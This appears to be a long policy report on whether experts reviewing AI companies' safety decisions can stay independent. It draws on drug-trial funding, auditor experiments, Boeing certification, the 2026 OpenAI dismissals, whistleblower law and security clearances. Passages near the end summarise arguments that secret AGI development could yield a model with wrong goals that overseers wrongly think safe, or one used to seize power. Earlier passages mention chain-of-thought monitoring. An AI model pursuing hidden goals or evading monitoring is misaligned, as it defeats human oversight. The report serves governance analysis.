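A much larger gap appeared at a 2005 FDA meeting about COX-2 inhibitors, a class of painkillers. Lurie and colleagues recount that committee members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for the other members. Without those consultants, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. The meeting became famous because its result was so extreme, and the averages are a better guide to what usually happens.

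The averages may still be too low for unscreened experts. The FDA reviews members' financial disclosure forms for conflicts, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. People with the largest stakes may therefore never have voted.

The FDA doesn't screen members of the public who speak at its advisory committee meetings the way it screens committee members. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, reviewed 18 studies and found mixed evidence that financial ties are linked to members' votes. Speakers with financial ties, however, had 3.0 to 6.1 times the odds of praising the product. Some of that gap probably reflects whom companies invite, since Lurie and colleagues counted 47 cases in which a sponsor flew a speaker to a meeting.

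### Research that companies pay for

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a Cochrane review, combined 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Company-funded studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, though Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on conclusions as low quality. Only four papers compared findings about harm, too few to establish whether company funding affects those too.

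The company-funded studies were as well run as the others by most of the usual standards, and better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. Someone who checked only the methods would have missed the bias. But the conclusions of company-funded studies agreed with their results less often.

Animal research on statins, which lower cholesterol, shows that studies with weaker results can still reach more favourable conclusions. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reports larger benefits in the studies that had no industry money. Yet 18 of the 19 studies with industry money reached a conclusion in favour of the drug, compared with 21 of the 28 others. This difference is just small enough that it could be due to chance.

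Experts who review decisions about AI often judge evidence gathered by others, and sponsorship may affect that kind of work too. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* compares published reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. Three of the four reviews with funding from the sweetener industry had favourable results, compared with one of the 23 reviews without declared industry funding. Four reviews are far too few to show how big the effect is, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

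An AI company's risk report could likewise describe sound tests but draw stronger conclusions than the results support. Outside reviewers should check the conclusions separately from the tests, as METR did with Anthropic's report in May 2026.

### Bias without dishonesty

Many of the auditors in Gujarat must have known their figures were false. But Ethical Systems' *Conflicts of Interest* attributes much of the problem in professional life to bias that well-meaning people don't notice in themselves. This would explain how an expert can be influenced and sincerely deny it.

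Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether conflicts of interest change expert judgement in a study of 139 professional auditors at a large American accounting firm. Each auditor read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. The researchers told half of the auditors to imagine that the company in the case had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time, and the second group 21%.

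The eight-point gap is notable because the auditors had no real client to please or fee to lose. They were also on guard against bias, having recently come from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and having signed a consent form with "Auditor independence and bias" in its title. When the auditors gave their own view of the correct figures, those working for the company were again more generous, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

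A second experiment looked at whether people believe their own biased judgements. Moore and colleagues recruited 112 members of the public and put them in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each. The advisers gave a public opinion on the value of a company, then a private one that only the experimenter would see. A panel of professors had valued the company at $14 million, and advisers earned an extra $3 if their private figure came within $3 million of that. This gave them a reason to be accurate in private, but their private figures were still biased towards their clients' interests.

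Moore and colleagues conclude that the advisers had come to believe what they said. One explanation they offer is that people who have argued for one side remember its arguments more easily when they later try to be impartial. But three dollars is a weak incentive to reconsider, and amateurs in a laboratory may be easier to sway than specialists.

Deliberate deception and honest bias call for different remedies. Repeating measurements and threatening the loss of work can deter an auditor who invents readings, but will do less to deter reviewers who believe their own conclusions, because they don't expect a check to prove them wrong. Removing the conflict of interest, or asking someone without one to judge the same evidence, can help in both cases.

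### When experts disclose their conflicts

Jamal, Marshall and Tan (2016) point out in *Does Disclosure of Conflict of Interest Increase or Decrease Bias?* that rules on auditor independence are based on the assumption that people become less biased when they disclose a conflict. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore had challenged that assumption in 2002. According to James R. Martin's summary of their article, they argued that investors can't work out how much to allow for a disclosed conflict, and that auditors who disclose one might become more biased.

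In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of a jar of coins that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Each person got a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. Advisers who gained from high guesses suggested inflated values, and they inflated them further when the guesser knew about the incentive. Guessers who knew discounted the advice, but not by enough, and they did worse than guessers who hadn't been told.

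The advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected the guessers to discount their advice. They may also have felt that the guessers were responsible for any mistake once they had been warned. The second explanation is more worrying for AI, because a reviewer who has published a long list of ties could feel free to stop worrying about them.

Disclosure looked better under some conditions in later experiments. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. When advisers knew they would have to disclose it, many turned it down, and the advice improved. In other experiments, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people felt awkward about rejecting advice after the adviser had disclosed a conflict, because rejection would look like an accusation. People felt less pressure when they could decide in private or when they learned of the conflict from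 someone else.

An AI evaluator's ties should therefore be published before the evaluator accepts an assignment, while it can still refuse the money or the work. Someone else should tell the company's board about those ties, and the board should discuss the findings without the evaluator present.

### Do companies just hire people who agree with them?

A drug company might invite doctors onto its advisory board because they already admire its drug. Their votes would then favour the company even if its money had no effect on them. Neither Pham-Kanter's comparison nor the Cochrane review can rule this out. To explain their odd result about rivals, Lurie and colleagues similarly suggest that a tie to any drug company may be a sign of sympathy with the industry in general.

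Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide who gets the conflict. In the accounting study, the auditors didn't choose whether to imagine working for the company or the investor. In Gujarat, some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new system than at a plant that had hired it, so honest firms choosing the new system can't explain the results. When Duflo and colleagues also accounted for the repeat measurements, the firms still reported more honestly under the new system, but the estimate was less certain (p = 0.12).

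In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, Oostrom (2024) tested the objection without an experiment, by comparing trials that studied the same pair of psychiatric drugs but had different funders. For example, the drug company Wyeth funded 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of those trials, but in only one of three with other funding. The drugs were the same in every trial, so Wyeth's confidence in its product can't explain the difference.

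Across 509 published trials, a drug looked 0.17 standard deviations more effective when its own manufacturer was involved. That is about half the average advantage a drug had over the weakest treatment in its trial. Manufacturers' trials tended to come earlier in a drug's life, when results might be unusually good, but adjusting for the drug's age only reduced the effect to 0.14.

Oostrom also found that the objection is partly right. Companies tend to fund trials of more effective drugs and to test them against weaker competitors, so simply comparing company-funded trials with others overstates the effect of the funding.

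Most of the remaining effect seems to come from companies being more likely to publish trials in which their own drug did well. When Oostrom added unpublished trials, the gap between funders shrank considerably. The effect was also smaller for trials that researchers had registered in advance, a step that makes unwelcome results harder to hide. Patients, doses and trial lengths were similar whoever funded the trial.

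The medical figures therefore probably overstate how far money sways individual researchers' judgement, but they also show that a company can bias a body of evidence without influencing any researcher's judgement. A company that can veto a review, as Anthropic could with METR's in October 2026, could leave the public with a misleading picture even if every reviewer it admitted was impartial.

The right remedy depends on whether the company persuaded the reviewer or picked one who already agreed, though the difference may not matter much to someone reading a favourable review. Having reviewers sell their shares removes a financial interest but doesn't change their prior opinions, so it won't help if the company picked them for those opinions. In that case, someone other than the company would have to choose the reviewers.

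### What carries over to AI

Like an AI review panel, an FDA committee judges one company's product from complicated evidence. But a government agency appoints and screens the committee's members, while AI companies mostly choose their own outside reviewers. In that respect AI evaluation is more like Gujarat's old system, where conflicts of interest had much larger effects.

Reviewers of AI decisions would find it harder to get away with inventing results, because company staff and other evaluators can often rerun a test. Unintentional bias may be a bigger problem. Nobody can measure in advance whether a model will cause a disaster over the next year, the way an engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again ten days later. Reviewers have to weigh incomplete evidence, and according to Martin's summary of the 2002 article, very little ambiguity is enough to bias people's judgement.

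Reputation may offer some protection. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors have better incentives in markets with only a few large firms, because each firm has more to lose from a scandal. METR is well known enough for a scandal to hurt it. But Duflo and colleagues add that in the United States, even very concentrated markets haven't kept reports reliable without oversight from a regulator.

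Researchers could measure the effect on AI reviewers directly by adapting the accounting experiment. They could give experienced evaluators the same risk report, tell half that the developer had hired them and the rest that a regulator had, and compare the verdicts. The few real reviews of 2026 are much harder to learn from. For example, METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration was higher than the company's own, but METR had also counted unreleased models, so the gap can't be attributed to Anthropic's interests.

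Findings from the other fields can at least suggest how a bias of a given size would affect reviews of AI models. As an invented starting point, suppose that half of all new models are safe to release, and that a reviewer without ties approves 75% of the safe ones and 20% of the unsafe ones. The table shows what happens if both approval rates rise by 10 percentage points, as in the drug votes, or by 23 points, as in Gujarat.

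| Reviewer | Safe models approved | Unsafe models approved | Chance that an approved model is safe | Chance that a rejected model is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 75% | 20% | 79% | 24% |
| Bias of 10 points | 85% | 30% | 74% | 18% |
| Bias of 23 points | 98% | 43% | 70% | 3% |

Approval from a biased reviewer is still some evidence that a model is safe, but the larger bias more than doubles the number of unsafe models approved. Rejection becomes more convincing as the bias grows, because it goes against the reviewer's own interest. A board should therefore take an objection from a shareholder or a paid evaluator very seriously, and seek a second opinion before relying on their approval. For a reviewer whose friends and funders want AI to slow down, approval is the more convincing verdict.

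## Can safety researchers who work or have worked for an AI company judge its decisions independently?

A company's safety staff know its models better than any outside reviewer, but they also have more to lose by criticising those models. They know which tests a team skipped for lack of time, and can ask the colleague who ran an experiment what went wrong. Outside investigators depend on that knowledge. When METR and Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face break-in, their main technical contact at OpenAI was the safety researcher Tomek Korbak.

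Employees also raise alarms, so a salary doesn't always keep them silent. Korbak and a colleague, Mikita Balesni, led an influential paper on catching misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. After the break-in, more than a thousand staff at the top AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Jasmine Wang, another OpenAI researcher, had coined the letter's term for slower development, "pacing". *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, in Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, quotes her guess that the signatories made up 8–10% of all employees at frontier AI companies. The rest are harder to interpret, because some disagreed with the letter and others may have been afraid to sign it.

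Companies usually hand over share awards in instalments, and staff who leave or lose their jobs forfeit the rest. Suppose an employee has yet to receive $1.2 million of shares. If raising an objection adds five percentage points to the chance of dismissal, the employee loses an average of $60,000 by objecting (0.05 × $1,200,000), even if the share price doesn't change. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned over the dangers of AI, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his shares were due. Few people would give up that much, and someone who has to resign to speak freely can't review the company's next model.

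Managers also decide who works on the newest models and who can open which files, and a researcher's reputation may depend on both. The experiments with accountants suggest that an employer can influence even people who think they are being impartial.

### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had parted ways with three safety researchers. According to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The three were Korbak, Balesni and Wang.

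They told their side publicly a week later. In a post included in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that he was called into a meeting with OpenAI's head of safety and told that the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He said OpenAI gave him one reason, verbally and without examples, which was the way he had communicated with METR, even though talking to METR had been his job. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

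Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a hint that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. In their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, the three researchers wrote that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

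Wang, by contrast, wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for work and couldn't get the IT department to revoke it afterwards.

OpenAI denied that it had dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a note in which the company's research leaders said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers' letter described. They also promised to keep forgiving good-faith mistakes. OpenAI told NPR that all three researchers had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It gave no details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

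Some facts favour OpenAI. Opening an executive's email is a recognisable reason for dismissal, and Wang disputes the circumstances more than the act. All three had publicly criticised the company or the industry while employed there. Korbak had posted that he was very happy to be allowed to say how unhappy he was with much of what OpenAI did. He and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR, but in November OpenAI named METR as one of its embedded assessors.

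Other facts favour the researchers. OpenAI dismissed three prominent advocates of outside scrutiny at once, and two of them say it cited their contact with evaluators. Korbak says the company put nothing in writing, so he had no specific charge to answer. The public evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right, and both could be partly true, since a company may punish a troublesome employee for a real breach that it would have overlooked in someone else.

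The effect on other staff depends less on who is right. According to CNBC (2026), Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. The researchers had asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would help even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, because an evaluator learns much less from staff who have to guess what they may say. OpenAI's leadership said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 31 October to protect whistleblowers.

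### Ways to protect an employee's judgement

A safety team could answer to the board instead of managers, as the head of internal audit does at many listed companies. OpenAI's leads for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, a spokesperson told The Next Web (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). If the board's safety committee set their pay and had to approve their dismissal, a manager alone couldn't remove a critic. Korbak, Balesni and Wang wrote to the committee only after they had lost their jobs.

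A board can also fail to protect staff who bring concerns to it. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for alleged leaking, as Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Aschenbrenner says the company used the allegation as a pretext to punish him for taking security concerns to the board. Boards can also lose disputes with management. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, and 95% of the staff signed a letter telling them to reinstate him and resign, as Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* recounts. Many of those employees hoped to sell shares in a deal that the dismissal had put at risk.

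Another protection is the right to put dissent on record. The company would attach an employee's written objection to the safety case, and whoever made the decision would have to answer it. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can file a "differing professional opinion", which a panel reviews.

A researcher's objection has to reach the person who makes the decision. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol argued against launching in cold weather, and their managers overruled them. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster found that the officials who made the final decision didn't know the engineers still objected. A written objection also bears its author's name, so few people will use their right to file one if they expect to lose their jobs for it.

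An anonymous poll avoids that problem. A company could ask everyone who worked on a model whether it is safe to release, and send the totals straight to the board. On a small team, though, a manager may be able to guess who said what, and staff who fear phone searches won't trust a survey on a company laptop.

Survey researchers use a method called randomised response when people may be unwilling to answer a question openly. Each person secretly tosses a coin. Those who get heads answer "unsafe" whatever they think, and those who get tails answer honestly, so nobody can tell whether a particular "unsafe" was sincere. Suppose 60 of 100 people answer "unsafe". About 50 of them did so because of the coin. The other ten came from the roughly 50 who answered honestly, which suggests that 20% of the staff think the model is unsafe. However, the coin toss makes the estimate less precise. With 100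 people the plausible range is about 1% to 39%, and with a team of six the result would be worthless. Secrecy also doesn't remove the financial conflict of interest for respondents, most of whom own shares in the company.

Safety staff could sell the shares they already have, but not awards that are still to come, and a lock-up after a stock-market listing may delay the sale. A company could replace future awards with fixed cash payments that continue for a set period after a dismissal, which would remove much of the $60,000 cost in the earlier example. The employee would still want to keep the salary and the work. And if the company's value were rising fast, safety staff on cash would earn less than colleagues with shares, so some of the best might move to other teams.

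### Whistleblower law in California and Congress

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the dangers that AI researchers worry about aren't illegal. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this complaint in an open letter in June 2024, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch recall in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026). One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million of OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. The law offered him little protection, but press coverage led OpenAI to drop the demand that year.

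California has since passed a law for this situation, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Its whistleblower provisions took effect on 1 January 2026 and protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report violations of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers may not retaliate against employees for these reports or enforce contracts that forbid them.

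The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates, and show reports and responses to officers and directors at least once a quarter. This gives staff a legal route to the board, although the company still runs the channel.

The act also makes retaliation easier to prove. An employee has to show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. This could matter a great deal when the two sides give different reasons for a dismissal. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had objected to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues observe that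 almost nobody could prove such a dismissal was retaliation.

SB 53 might not have helped the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October. The law protects reports to California's attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors and colleagues with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. METR isn't on that list. Korbak's months of internal warnings might qualify if he reasonably believed that the loss of monitoring created a catastrophic risk, but his conversations with METR probably wouldn't. The law therefore leaves a gap in protection for employees who help outside evaluators, as companies increasingly ask their staff to do.

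Congress has not passed an equivalent law. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with three Democratic and two other Republican senators. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block, but the bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

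The bill would protect employees and independent contractors who report a failure to respond to a substantial danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. Including contractors might help evaluators whom a company pays directly. Workers could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and those who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and double back pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2026). Like California's law, the bill does not cover conversations with a private evaluator.

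The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. They may do better next time, because Democrats won both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026) and the bill already has support in both parties. California's law could also change. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control, according to the office of one of its sponsors, cited by Saxena in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The final wording would determine whether employees in California kept their present protection.

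Even under a good law, a court may take years to award an employee back pay. By then the model will have been released, and the employee will have lost the familiarity with the company's systems that made their judgement valuable.

### What happened when Boeing's employees certified Boeing's aircraft

Aviation has a much longer history of asking employees to judge their own company. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets manufacturers' staff do some of the checks. It used to appoint individual company engineers, who answered to the FAA on technical matters. Under a system created in 2005, it instead authorises the company, which selects and manages the employees who act on the FAA's behalf.

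For a new aircraft, the manufacturer first submits plans showing how it will meet each safety requirement. The FAA decides which checks to keep and which to delegate to the company's employees. For a delegated check, company engineers design and test the part, and a colleague authorized to act for the FAA examines the evidence and decides whether the part meets the rules. The FAA then certifies the aircraft. Boeing had about 1,500 people in this system when it developed the 737 MAX, and the FAA office that supervised them had about 45.

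Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a wrong reading from a single sensor. Investigators then asked why nobody had stopped the design.

The House transportation committee's final report of September 2020 described built-in conflicts of interest in the structure that delegated authority to Boeing employees. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, which the committee obtained, 39% of respondents with this authority said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing therefore had a clear warning, but the survey alone didn't remove the pressure.

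The committee also described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly. The pilot judged the result catastrophic. Several employees with delegated authority knew about the test. They had the access, the skill and a formal duty to the FAA, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency.

Delegation alone doesn't explain the crashes. Boeing gave the FAA an incomplete picture of how powerful the software had become, so FAA engineers could have missed the danger even if they had delegated less of the work. FAA managers also sided with Boeing against their own specialists over protection for the aircraft's rudder cables, so government employees were susceptible to pressure too. A separate committee of experts, which the transportation secretary appointed, concluded in January 2020 that delegation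 was effective and should continue.

Congress kept delegation but changed the terms in December 2020. The FAA now has to approve each employee who acts for it at the large manufacturers and assign that employee an FAA adviser. A supervisor who interferes with these employees' work breaks the law. Congress also gave employees of aircraft manufacturers the whistleblower protection that airline workers already had.

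In February 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress reported that Boeing's new management structure had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation but hadn't removed them. Five years after the second crash, and with a regulator watching Boeing closely, the panel found that the company could still retaliate against employees through their pay and through decisions about whom to furlough.

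Safety staff at an AI company are in a weaker position than the Boeing employees were. A Boeing engineer with delegated authority could refuse to approve a part and could contact the regulator. The FAA could also take work back from the company, and did so in 2019 when it stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft. AI companies don't need approval from any American agency to release a model, so their safety staff can advise against a release but have no legal power to delay it.

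The most useful idea to borrow is the outside adviser. Each senior safety employee could have a named contact at an evaluator or a government institute, with written permission to discuss defined subjects, so the company couldn't easily treat the conversation itself as misconduct. Managers would also find it harder to replace a sceptic with someone more accommodating if the board or a regulator had to approve the appointment or removal of the person who signs the company's risk reports.

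### Former employees

People who leave a company keep much of what they know and no longer answer to its managers. But they may still own shares in it, have friends there and be bound by confidentiality, and some leave with a grudge. Two appointments in 2026 show how differently governments can handle such ties.

Collin Burns worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic before he became head of CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, in April. He started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to people who spoke to The Washington Post (summarised in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days*, 2026). Officials objected to his work for Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration, and some senior figures hadn't known about the appointment in advance. The Commerce Department gave a milder account in *Trump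 Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), saying that Burns was still going through onboarding when it chose someone else.

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, said Burns had given up valuable Anthropic shares and moved across the country for the job. If so, Burns had already dealt with the clearest financial conflict. Federal ethics rules could have addressed much of the rest, since they generally bar new officials from matters involving a recent employer for a year unless their agency allows it. Recusal would have been awkward, because CAISI tests models from only a few companies and its director would have had to hand work on one of the most important to a deputy. But the reported objection was mainly to Burns's association with a company the White House was fighting, which recusal would not have changed.

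CAISI's leadership was unstable after his removal. MeriTalk reported that his replacement, Chris Fall, a scientist who had spent his career in government and academia, left after three months. In November the centre still had no permanent head and its staff were reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The government had avoided a possible conflict of interest, but it had also lost a director with inside knowledge of two of the companies.

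Matt Clifford tried to hold a public post and a company job at once. He chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research, including work on AI safety. Officials learned on 31 July that he intended to join Anthropic to manage its international affairs. In August they agreed that he could stay at ARIA if he stepped aside from decisions that might benefit Anthropic and didn't use ARIA's information to help the company.

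Anthropic announced the appointment of Matt Clifford, then chair of ARIA, on 2 September. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, called it a "clear conflict of interest" (Jones, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*). Clifford decided to resign from ARIA on 6 September, saying he didn't want the new role to distract from its work.

Clifford agreed to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor. The science minister set out stricter terms for those two months in a letter to Onwurah (McDonald, 2026). ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic, and had to report to the government every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. These terms show why recusal works badly for a chair. Clifford could leave the room when Anthropic came up, but many decisions about AI research affect Anthropic even when nobody mentions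 it. ARIA also had to give up possible partnerships to accommodate its chair.

Clifford's overlapping jobs were an easier case than most, because nobody needs to chair a public funding body while working for a company it might fund. Experts who have left an AI company are a harder case. A cooling-off period would give them time to sell their shares and let their loyalties and grievances fade. American aviation law already has a rule for moves in the other direction, from regulator to company. It restricts an airline from using a former FAA inspector to represent it before the agency for two years after the inspector oversaw that airline.

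How many reviewers the rule excludes depends heavily on how it is written. Suppose that five people who would make good reviewers leave each of four AI companies every year, and that their inside knowledge stays useful for three years. The table shows how many would be available at any time to review one company's model.

| Cooling-off rule | Reviewers available |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| One year, former employer only | 55 |
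| Two years, former employer only | 50 |
| One year, all AI companies | 40 |
| Two years, all AI companies | 20 |

A two-year ban on reviewing any AI company removes two-thirds of the pool, and the 20 people left are those whose knowledge is most out of date. A ban limited to the former employer removes far fewer people, but it is weaker because people often move between rivals. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, left for Anthropic in August 2024 and had joined a third company by the following February, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. The ban also needs a limit on owning shares in any AI company, since people who leave one may still have shares in it.

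Rules about future jobs also affect recruitment. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and a researcher might not join if working there for a year meant being barred from the best-paying employers for the next two. An evaluator or a government could make the rules easier to accept by paying people during the waiting period, as some financial firms do, but METR would need much more money to do this.

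A one-year wait seems a sensible starting point for former employees who would write or vote on the conclusions of a review of their old company. It covers the period when loyalties and outstanding share awards matter most, and leaves most of the pool of experts available. During that year they could still give evidence to the panel, as could current staff, provided the company has agreed in writing not to punish them for it.

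## How does a security clearance affect an expert's independence?

A reviewer who wants to know whether a model could help attack a power grid may need classified information, which the government keeps secret because its release could harm national security. Even with the company's permission, the reviewer needs a security clearance to see it. American officials grant clearances to people they judge can be trusted with secrets. They don't test whether a person is impartial, so someone with $2 million of shares in an American AI company could get one. A clearance can make a reviewer depend less on the company for evidence and more on the government.

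### How an American clearance works

An expert can get a security clearance only if a federal agency, or a contractor that does classified work for one, sponsors them and shows that the job requires access. An agency can therefore exclude an expert whose views it dislikes by not sponsoring them. An AI company with classified contracts can sponsor its own staff, so some experts may owe their clearance to the company under review. Foreign citizens can only rarely get access, and it is limited, so Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who are Canadian, would not normally qualify.

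Candidates next undergo a background investigation. They list their past addresses, jobs, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests, and investigators check records and interview people who know them. Officials then weigh the results against thirteen guidelines. Close ties abroad can count against a candidate, which is a serious obstacle in a field with so many immigrants. Mishandling an employer's confidential information can also count against a candidate, so the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 would probably have to answer the company's accusations again. People who have never quarrelled with an employer have an easier time, so the process may favour discreet experts over those who raise alarms.

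A reviewer with a clearance can read a classified document only if the official who controls it decides that the reviewer needs it for the job, a rule known as need-to-know. That official has much the same power as a company that chooses which documents an evaluator reads, and the reviewer may never learn that an important document exists.

Agencies keep their most sensitive secrets in compartments, each with its own list of people who may see it. One panel member might know how well a model finds flaws in military software, while another knows what Chinese models can do. If they don't have access to each other's compartments, they can't lawfully tell each other what they know. Each may also wrongly believe that nobody else on the panel is worried.

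People with security clearances promise never to disclose classified information. Those with access to compartmented information generally agree to let the government review what they write on related subjects before they publish it. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for this review. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take his earnings from it, although the government hadn't claimed that the book contained classified information.

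A dissenter can still say in public that a model should not have been released, as long as the opinion reveals nothing secret. But the reasons may be classified, and officials can reply that the dissenter has left out the facts that matter. The rules forbid officials from classifying information to hide a mistake or avoid embarrassment, though the agency that made the mistake is often the first to decide what is secret. Intelligence staff and contractors can take urgent concerns to an inspector general and then to the intelligence committees in Congress, which can hear the secret reasons that the public can't.

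The government can also revoke a clearance. The holder normally receives a written explanation and can appeal, but only within the executive branch. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that a federal employment board could not review the reasons for denying a clearance, and judges have been reluctant to do so since. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revoke the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the government's cybersecurity agency who had rejected Trump's claims of fraud in the 2020 election. The order also suspended clearances at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs worked, and he resigned a week later. An evaluator with several cleared staff could lose all of their clearances because one of them criticized the government publicly, so it would have a reason to discourage dissent.

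### Kokotajlo's argument against secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who refused to sign the company's non-disparagement promise, now leads the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. In April 2025 he described the risks of developing AGI in secret in the project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means an AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task.

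Kokotajlo estimated that companies had new capabilities for three to nine months before announcing them. He expected the first company to build AGI to keep it quiet for longer, because its leaders would fear a public backlash, faster competition and a government shutdown. Only a few dozen people would then check whether the system was safe. A similarly small group of company leaders and White House officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously.

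The president wouldn't have the technical knowledge to judge the company's safety case. He could ask outside experts, but Kokotajlo predicted that the White House would bring in few of them because each one might leak. Telling the president could even make dissent harder, because a president who had approved the secret project might treat a whistleblower as a traitor and could help the company discredit them.

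Kokotajlo thought this arrangement would most likely produce an AI that had the wrong goals but that its overseers believed was safe. Even if the AI worked as intended, a handful of people would control it and might use it to seize power.

Kokotajlo's remedies would widen the discussion without giving away the model. Chief executives would promise not to train AGI in secret. Once a model reached agreed scores on certain tests, the company would have to publish what its best internal systems could do. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to every model the company was using internally. The company would also publish its safety case, invite comments, and let employees criticise it online without approval. He estimated that these measures would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower into examining the models and the safety case.

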